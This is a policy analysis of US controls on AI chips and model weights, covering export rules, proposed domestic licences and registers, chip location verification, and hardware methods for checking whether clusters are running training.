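The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China still requires a more limited count of domestic sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. To show that it complies, the seller only has to add up its US sales into one total per product.

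### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also added model weights to the export control list, as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if their training, including later fine-tuning, had used at least 10^26 operations. A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial for countries outside the list of allies. But an exception allowed companies based in a listed country to store the weights in most of the world if the site met the security conditions.

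The Bureau of Industry and Security based its threshold on training compute, which it considered a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The Energy Department could give an opinion on this comparison, as could the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

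Exempting closed models that are no better than a freely downloadable one is reasonable for export control, since nobody needs to steal them. It would work badly for safety oversight, because the release of a powerful open model would free closed models of similar ability from scrutiny even though they were no less dangerous than before. The entry also excluded all published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained on more than 10^26 operations. A domestic overseer would want to know about a very large training run whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

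The entry affected cloud providers inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make a company ask questions before going ahead with a deal. It added one for cases such as a provider in Virginia helping to train a model of this size for the American subsidiary of an Indian company. Since the weights might well end up in India, the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export them. BIS encouraged providers with domestic customers to make further checks of this kind. The chip count was therefore not the only part of the rule that applied to American data centres, although BIS wanted these checks only because of a possible export.

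### How the rule ended

BIS brought the rule into force on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, under President Trump, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and several partner governments had objected to the rule.

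The administration then drafted requirements based on cluster size, but withdrew the draft in March 2026. That approach would have been easier to adapt for domestic use than a list of favoured countries, because regulators could distinguish American companies by the size of their clusters but not by country.

For eighteen months the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the entry for model weights and several of the licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts remain, an exception for chips still being manufactured and the worldwide reach of the provision that applies American export rules to foreign-made chips made with American technology.

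### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

The new rule deals with rented chips, which BIS had long treated as outside the EAR. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about how the rules apply, that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, relates the opinion to how BIS has generally understood "export". A company exports when it ships hardware out of the country, sends software abroad or lets someone abroad download it. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server receives neither hardware nor software, as long as the customer cannot download the program.

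The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would amend ECRA to close the gap that lets Chinese companies rent chips abroad. BIS could then control a foreign person's use of a chip over a network much as it controls the chip's export. In principle this could cover a chip in a Texas data centre, since the control would depend on who uses the chip, not where it goes. But the user would have to be foreign, so the bill would not cover an American developer using chips in the same data centre.

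BIS acted without the bill by making the export of a chip depend on who will rent it, without declaring that the rental itself is an export. According to Wiley, the 2009 position still stands in part, but the new rule narrows it considerably. In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

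### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Under this end-use control, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

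The test of "knowledge" comes from the EAR, as it did in the 2024 cloud proposal, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking about its customers. If it sells 5,000 chips to an operator in Malaysia that has publicly named a Chinese developer as its main tenant, it would probably be held to know about that tenant. BIS expects sellers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on ECRA to impose these duties without first asking for public comment. It is accepting comments now that the rule is in force.

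Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the control harder to avoid:

- The 12 million TPP can be at one data centre or spread across several "linked data centres".
- A change of use after the sale can require a licence. If a data centre that used to serve local banks starts renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator may need one, even if it had no part in the original export.
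- Building the chips into a foreign-made server makes no difference, however small the American share of the finished product.
- Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports.

The replacement rule adds a licence requirement for five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Under the exemption for American-headquartered buyers, the company making the shipment files the report. The buyer does not have to file anything, including a report on its chips in the United States, which the Diffusion Rule might have required. The replacement therefore provides less information for domestic oversight than the Diffusion Rule.

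Section 744.24 does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as one on shipments to "overseas data centers", and the three actions that require a licence all involve a foreign country. Under the EAR, an export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a foreign country. A delivery within the United States is none of these, so a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Texas does not trigger this control, though other export rules may limit what it can do with them.

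If an operator's data centre in Texas shares work with its data centre in Malaysia, it is unclear whether the computing power that the Texas site supplies to a Chinese customer counts towards the 12 million TPP. Even if it does, the licence would be for the chips going to Malaysia.

### The thresholds and a training run

At the peak speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster at the November threshold of 758 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in

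10^26 ÷ (758 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or a little over ten years. The table makes the same calculation for the other limits, assuming in each case that all the chips work together on one model.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre threshold, November 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 10.4 years |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
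| Certificate goes to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | 181 days |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 72 days |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 58 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

BIS set the November threshold low to deny Chinese companies any significant amount of computing power, including for running finished models, rather than to identify frontier training runs. If Congress applied it within the United States, that threshold would cover many companies and research centres that are far from the frontier.

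The limits in the Diffusion Rule are closer to the scale of frontier training, but they would not have kept anyone below 10^26 operations, because a cap on chips only limits how fast a developer can train, and a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have reached that total in two months. BIS wanted to keep other countries about a generation behind the leaders, and for validated companies it relied on the separate ban on training the largest models outside the listed countries.

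A domestic threshold could be based on the size of run the overseer wants to catch. Finishing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,000 H100s, or 509 million TPP, which is 42 times the November threshold. To catch only runs of 10^27 operations, the threshold would be ten times higher, about the same as the 2027 limit for a national validated end user. Few sites would then need a licence, since Epoch AI counts only about 60 very large sites worldwide.

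### A domestic data-centre licence

Companies would have sought validated end-user status because it spared them from needing export licences. An American company buying chips for use in the United States needs no export licence, so it would gain nothing from the status. For the status to be useful domestically, Congress would first have to forbid anyone to install or operate more than a set amount of AI computing power in the United States without approval. Existing law may already allow BIS to impose such a rule, but the text of the EAR offers little support for that.

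The Diffusion Rule required the chips' owner to apply, along with the operator if that was a different company. Used domestically, this requirement would leave out the most important party, the developer that rents the site. A domestic rule could cover the developer by borrowing another of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, under which an applicant that could not vouch for every condition itself had to name the other companies involved and could be asked for their written assurances. In New Mexico, Oracle could apply as the owner and OpenAI could sign the assurances about training. This would give the overseer a signed statement from the company that knows what the chips are doing, which the 2024 cloud proposal would not have done. A company that both owns the chips and trains the models, as Google does, would sign for everything.

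Most of the other conditions would need only modest changes:

| Condition for validated end users | Domestic version |
|---|---|
| Count of chips by site, twice a year | The same, with the main user of each cluster |
| 180 days' notice before chips go to a new site | Notice before a large new site opens |
| Customer list (national status only) | List of customers above a set number of chips |
| Yearly security certificate from an accredited assessor | The same, wherever frontier weights are stored |
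| No training of the largest models outside listed countries | No training above a set size until the developer has met its safety duties |
| Records kept for five years, with on-site reviews | The same |

The licence could do most for safety through its condition on training. For example, it could forbid a site's operator to start a training run above 10^27 operations until the developer had notified the government, submitted a plan for protecting the weights and agreed to have the model tested for dangerous capabilities. The developer would have much the same duties as under a direct reporting law, but the operator could also lose its licence if the developer ignored them.

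The government would also need a suitable penalty. Under the Diffusion Rule, the main threat was that BIS would withdraw a company's validated status or refuse it more chips. That is serious for a company that must keep buying hardware, but its installed chips would keep working, so it could finish a training run already under way. A domestic licence would therefore need to let the government suspend a particular run, with a quick route to a court or another independent body because a mistaken suspension could be very expensive.

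A weaker version would not require permission for every large site. The government could attach domestic conditions to something companies already want from BIS, as the Diffusion Rule did when it made it easier for companies to build abroad in return for a chip count. BIS might do the same with the exemption for American companies in the five added countries, by asking each company that benefits from it to report its domestic clusters too. This could cover the large cloud companies quickly, but a developer with all its chips in the United States would not have to report anything, and a company that disliked the terms could avoid them by not expanding abroad.

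### Where a licence could fail

The most basic weakness is that a licence is tied to a building, whose use can change. A company could truthfully describe a new site as a place to run finished models, then decide a year later to train on it. The overseer could copy the November rule's provision on changes of use, but that provision works only if the operator notices the change and reports it. The overseer would still need a way to find out what the chips are doing.

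Companies could also stay below the threshold. With a limit of 32,000 H100s, a developer with 20,000 could still reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A developer could also spread its chips over several affiliates or sites. Counting the holdings of parents and subsidiaries together, as the Diffusion Rule did, would address the use of affiliates. The linked-data-centre test would help address the use of separate sites, but nearly all data centres are connected in some way, and it may be hard to say when they are working as one. Morrison Foerster names this test and the threshold as key issues for companies to raise in their comments on the November rule.

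Any fixed number will also go out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security set its allocations only up to 2027 and planned to review later ones every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments. A domestic regulator would have to review its numbers too, and companies would put pressure on it each time. It would also have to decide what to do about chips already installed. If the licence applied only to new purchases, the companies with the most computing power today would escape it until they replaced their machines. A deadline for existing sites, like the 90 days in the November rule, would be fairer.

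Safety conditions would be harder to check than security conditions. An inspector can see whether a server room has windows, but would have to judge whether a developer has adequately tested a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and the tests keep changing. BIS could rely on an existing federal programme to accredit security assessors, but a regulator might have to build one for safety testing. Until such a programme exists, companies might satisfy only the conditions that are easy to measure, and officials might take this as proof of safety.

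A regulator might also find it very hard to refuse or revoke a licence. By the time a problem appeared, a company could have spent billions of dollars on the site, and closing it would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Large companies can afford the lawyers and security staff that a licence requires, but a new competitor may not be able to, so the scheme could protect the companies it was meant to oversee from competition. A high threshold and a deadline for decisions would reduce this problem. The Diffusion Rule set a 30-day target for deciding complete applications for universal status.

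Finally, an agency can quickly withdraw a licensing requirement that rests on its own rule. Several departments spent about a year on the Diffusion Rule, and BIS abandoned it four months after issuing it, before any company had to comply. Companies that had started preparing for its conditions wasted their money. They would probably be slow to invest in a domestic scheme unless Congress wrote its main duties into law.

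## Verifying where chips are

Licences and chip counts depend on what companies report about their own hardware. Location verification, meaning any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale, could let an overseer check those reports.

Researchers developed location verification to catch smugglers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that over 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

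### Timing a reply

The leading method measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank paper, calls this the most promising approach. It has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
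3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Since the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server turns the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and they have to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 ms therefore comes from a chip no more than 1,000 km away.

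Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. If a chip replies within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of the server, which means Singapore or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply takes at least 26 ms. The owner can add delay, which makes the chip look further away, but can't reduce this minimum, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Singapore. A chip that is in Singapore may still fail the test because the network is busy, so the server repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply. Each landmark's fastest reply places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and using several landmarks narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap.

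The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance, because cables rarely run straight and the time the chip spends signing counts as travel time. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

The formula also assumes that the message travels by fibre. Radio signals cover about 300 km per ms, so a smuggler with a chain of radio relays could make a chip seem closer than it is. At that speed, a chip that replies within 10 ms could be at most 1,500 km away. A round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen would still take over 17 ms by radio.

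A stolen key is a more serious problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then use the key on an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer every challenge while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware "fingerprint" instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

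### Satellites, inspectors and registries

Satellite positioning such as GPS is far more precise than timing a reply. But its signals are weak and often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. IAPS considers timing a reply much harder to fake and still precise enough for export control.

An inspector who visits a site can read the serial numbers and see whether the machines are running. That is strong evidence for the day of the visit, but the owner can move the chips afterward. Abroad, inspectors also need travel money and usually the host government's consent.

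A serial-number registry records who owns each chip and where it is supposed to be. It can't show where a chip actually is, because it contains only what sellers and owners have reported. But the other methods depend on a record like this, since nobody can tell that a chip is in the wrong place without knowing where it should be. In June 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or transferred to a new owner. Those notices would supply most of the information needed for a registry of exported chips.

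### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers five families of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timing a chip's replies (termed "ping-based" verification in the paper) and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

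They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any of them. Because this result held across so many combinations of assumptions, it probably doesn't depend on any single one. The team would still use inspectors to follow up on leads from pings.

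CSET concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Doing so would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. CSET also warns that the methods have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

It mainly recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, and consider mandating one after a test period. It also recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or an outside organisation) be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. An outside organisation certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

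### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has the largest known deployment. In December 2025, it presented its software for managing fleets of chips as "opt-in". In May 2026, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported that the service was free and generally available, and described it as a way to monitor the health and integrity of large numbers of GPUs. In November 2026, Nvidia began to make monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

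On 30 November Nvidia went further. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, as many as in the single example cluster used earlier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence combines communication delays with telemetry (readings servers send about their own operation) to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. The results are meant for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

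Three days after the decision, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the tool but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The tool is limited because a smuggler who has taken delivery through a front company won't install it. Investigators will therefore learn most from sites that should be reporting and aren't. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is checking, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

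The deployment does weaken the argument that tracking is impractical. That argument was already weaker after November, when Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were technically doable.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in 2025 (H.R. 3447 in the House). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July, covers AI chips under export-control entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and products under two related entries. Commerce could narrow the list to products sold for AI data centres.

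The draft does not insist on pings. A "chip security mechanism" could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce is satisfied that the company keeps them under secure control
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
- another method that Commerce finds can show a chip's location with significant confidence.

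Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the later version of the bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country that allows, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. By the same deadline, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or there is evidence of tampering. A chip that stops responding would therefore have to be reported, after a reasonable time for repairs.

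Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman thinks these periods are far too long. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the basic checks, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods the government could put in place in about a year. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

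Another provision would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. This is the closest the Act comes to a registry.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten full-time staff and $12 million from 2026 to 2031 for the extra work. CBO also notes that companies involved in producing, selling or transferring AI chips would have to give Commerce information on request, even if they need no export licence. That could include a distributor that sells only to American customers, though Commerce would request the information to trace exports.

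The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, most likely by 42–0. Bill Huizenga's office gave that count in *UNANIMOUS*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Neither mentions any opposition. The committee's own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no count. Voice votes are not counted, so the 42–0 figure must come from a roll call, perhaps held after an earlier voice vote.

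The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office republished a news report that the bill would be in a package of amendments to the Senate version, along with two other chip bills (*Tech*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law but has not yet done so.

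### Does tracking make chips less secure?

Critics of the Act argue that any feature that reports on a chip gives attackers something to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that because manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, a hacker who found a flaw in the location feature could learn where the US government and military keep their chips, or disable them. The Center cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for law enforcement to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it the next year, and the government's support for the project collapsed.

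The Center also worried about future measures. The bill as introduced required Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips function, which the Center took to mean a remote "kill switch".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes is weaker than that. In the July 2025 draft, the clause says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a set area). The clause would not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under some other power.

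The supporters have the better argument on the narrower technical question. A chip that answers a ping only needs to sign a number and send it back. It does not have to accept commands from outside, whereas the Clipper chip failed in the part that gave outsiders access. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also maintains that pings don't enable government surveillance. Some risk remains because any software that listens to a network can contain a bug. Some sensitive sites also have no outside connection, and the Act's audit option would suit them better.

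Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry as well as a signed number, so a thief could steal more from it than from a tool that collects only the number. A government that wanted only location data could limit this security risk by asking for only the ping.

### The same chips at home

The Act would not require location checks on chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to chips that are exported or change hands abroad. But domestic checks could use much the same hardware. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain keys for attestation, a signed statement about a chip's identity or software, and an American operator could answer pings by running suitable software. A domestic rule could therefore probably work with these chips and would only have to require operators to turn the feature on.

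Ping-based verification would work less well for the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Under the July 2025 draft, an American-headquartered company could certify its overseas inventory on paper, so Google and Amazon would have little reason to build ping-based verification into their hardware. A domestic scheme that relied on Nvidia's tool would cover the New Mexico site that OpenAI uses but miss much of what Google and Anthropic run.

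Pings are also less useful for domestic oversight. Export-control officials only need to know whether a chip is in, say, Singapore or Shenzhen. An American overseer would want to know which building it is in, but a ping accurate to 32 km only narrows the location to a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres. In northern Virginia, that circle could contain well over a hundred data centres with many different owners.

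Inspectors, on the other hand, would be more useful in the United States than abroad. CSET's cost comparison concerned diverted chips scattered around the world. An American inspector could check a sample of 100,000 chips in one visit to a site in Texas, without needing a foreign government's permission. For the few dozen largest American sites, yearly visits might be cheaper than building a national network of landmark servers.

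### What a register would add

An overseer doesn't need a register to know that the giant sites exist, because Epoch AI already tracks them with satellite images and public documents. Medium-sized sites are harder to identify. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the example cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts. The 32,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw only about 45 megawatts, as many ordinary commercial data centres do. A satellite image shows the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the racks hold AI chips or web servers. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a site with the same computing power would be even harder to identify.

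A domestic register could fill that gap. Chip sellers would report each large sale, and owners would report where the chips went and when they were moved, resold, or scrapped. For the giant sites, the register would replace an estimate with a count and name the owner. For medium-sized sites, it might be the only evidence that they contain AI chips.

The register could leave out small holdings, such as a university's server, and cover only those above 1,000 H100s. A developer who wanted 32,000 unregistered H100s would then need at least 32 sites, each with no more than 1,000, and would have to make them work together. If the register added up holdings by parent company, as the Diffusion Rule did, the developer would have to register those chips too.

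A register that lists only a buyer's name and address can miss a foreign parent company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. Such a register would have shown them as American companies.

The register would need protection, since a list with the address of every large AI cluster in the country would interest spies and saboteurs. Military and intelligence sites would probably have to go on a separate, classified list. Companies may also contest the government's right to collect the data.

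### Could it find a hidden cluster?

In principle, an overseer could find undeclared chips by subtraction. Suppose sellers report delivering a million chips to American buyers, and owners account for 960,000. If the missing 40,000 were H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than 90 days. But the same gap would appear if 4% of all chips were spares, had failed or were still in a warehouse. An overseer could find a cluster of that size from the totals alone only if the register's error were well below 4%.

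Serial numbers help because they connect each missing chip to its last known owner. Poor record-keeping would be the likely explanation if the 40,000 missing chips had gone to 500 buyers, but if they had all gone to one company founded last year, someone should visit it. Utility records could show whether any of that company's buildings was drawing 50 megawatts or more.

Pings would add a little to this. If a chip responded from Ohio when the register listed it in Texas, the overseer would have a good lead. A chip that did not respond might be hidden, broken, switched off or on a closed network. The overseer could copy the Act's approach and require the owner to explain any long period without a response.

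A register, like a licence, would have to cover chips already installed. Even then, Google and Amazon could be the only sources of figures on the chips they make for themselves, so there would be no seller's report to check the owner's report against.

A large American developer has little reason to hide its chips, since it wants to impress investors, and its electricity suppliers and thousands of employees know where the data centres are. Hiding a new training run would be much easier. The developer could declare every chip correctly and not disclose the run, and neither the register nor the pings would change when the run began.

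## Learning what the chips are used for

Customer records, chip registries and location checks do not show what a cluster is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that registries and location checks are insufficient unless the regulator also knows what the chips are being used for.

Most research on verifying how AI chips are used focuses on treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides the problem into checking that declared work matches its description and checking that there is no undeclared work. A domestic overseer has the same two tasks, but they are easier because US authorities can fine or prosecute an American company, which they can't do to a foreign government.

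### Attestation of running software

Ansari's (2026) survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how the H100 attests to its software using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware (its built-in control software) has a valid signature. It then issues a signed report, which a protected part of the server's main processor verifies.

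To use this, an overseer would need a digital fingerprint of each program it had approved. It would then receive a signed answer showing whether the chip was running one of them. Cloud companies already sell the technology to customers who want to keep their data private from the provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another use that would suit CAISI. A developer and an evaluator agree on test code and run it on the developer's secret model and the evaluator's secret questions, and neither learns anything except the result.

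Attestation is less ready for monitoring a training run. Ansari, citing a 2025 source, reports that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs. Ansari therefore lists attestation for oversight among the mechanisms that still need research.

The overseer would also have to know what each approved program does. The same training code can teach a model cooking or virology, depending on the data. Developers probably also change their code many times during a large training run, and each change would produce a new fingerprint to review.

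### Re-running part of the work

A more informative check is to repeat some of the computation and see whether it gives the same result. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, drew up the plan on which much later work builds:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
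3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer produces the transcript that matches each saved copy.
4. The two sides securely check that training from the transcript would have produced those weights.

An inspector with a confirmed transcript can find out the total number of operations, the kind of data used, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The inspector can also test the model's abilities. Domestic oversight was one of the two settings Shavit considered, and he noted that regulators already make companies keep records to prove they follow the rules.

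Sampling keeps the number of inspections small. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, as calculated earlier. If the country has a million such chips, the run uses 3.2% of them, and the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen chips took part is 0.968^n. For 93 chips this is just under 5%, so an inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, as long as every chip kept its record.

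*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for catching false claims about training in scientific research, includes a current version of the re-running step. The scientist divides the run into segments and records the weights at the start and end of each one, as well as the order of the data. Before anyone knows which segments will be checked, the scientist publishes a fingerprint of these records so that any later change can be detected. The verifier then picks segments at random and runs them again. The resulting weights need not match the recorded ones exactly, so the verifier compares the difference between them with how much the weights changed during the segment.

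If 5% of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of them. If the earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days were split into 10,000 segments, 60 segments would be 0.6% of the work, which 600 H100s could repeat in another 90 days. A public body could afford that, but its machines would have to handle the developer's training data and weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

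No government yet uses such a system. Ansari rates proofs of training as needing research, and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data made to fool a partial re-run. A re-run also tests only what the developer has declared. To find an undeclared run, the overseer would need Shavit's chip records or some outside measurement.

### Reading the power supply

A chip's power use is one such measurement. During training, a model repeatedly processes a batch of data, works out its errors and updates its weights. During inference, when a finished model answers questions, the weights are not updated. In 2026, researchers published several tests of whether this difference shows up in power readings.

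Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals code or data. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy but mistook about 3% of other work for training. In a fleet of 100,000 chips all doing inference, that would produce about 3,000 false flags in each round of checks, so an overseer would have to look for large groups of flagged chips working together. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls.

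A sensor that belongs to the overseer avoids that dependence. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made five-second recordings. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. Training was recognizable mainly by the weight update, when the chip waits for memory and draws less power.

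The other approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an inspector who measures a chip's power while reviewing the code, and later checks only that the power still matches. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this approach on one H200 with a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 bursts of training inserted into declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

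The weakness is that the recordings have to cover everything the chip is allowed to do. When Kimpson recorded only text generation, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. At a company that tries new kinds of work every week, an overseer would constantly have to make new recordings.

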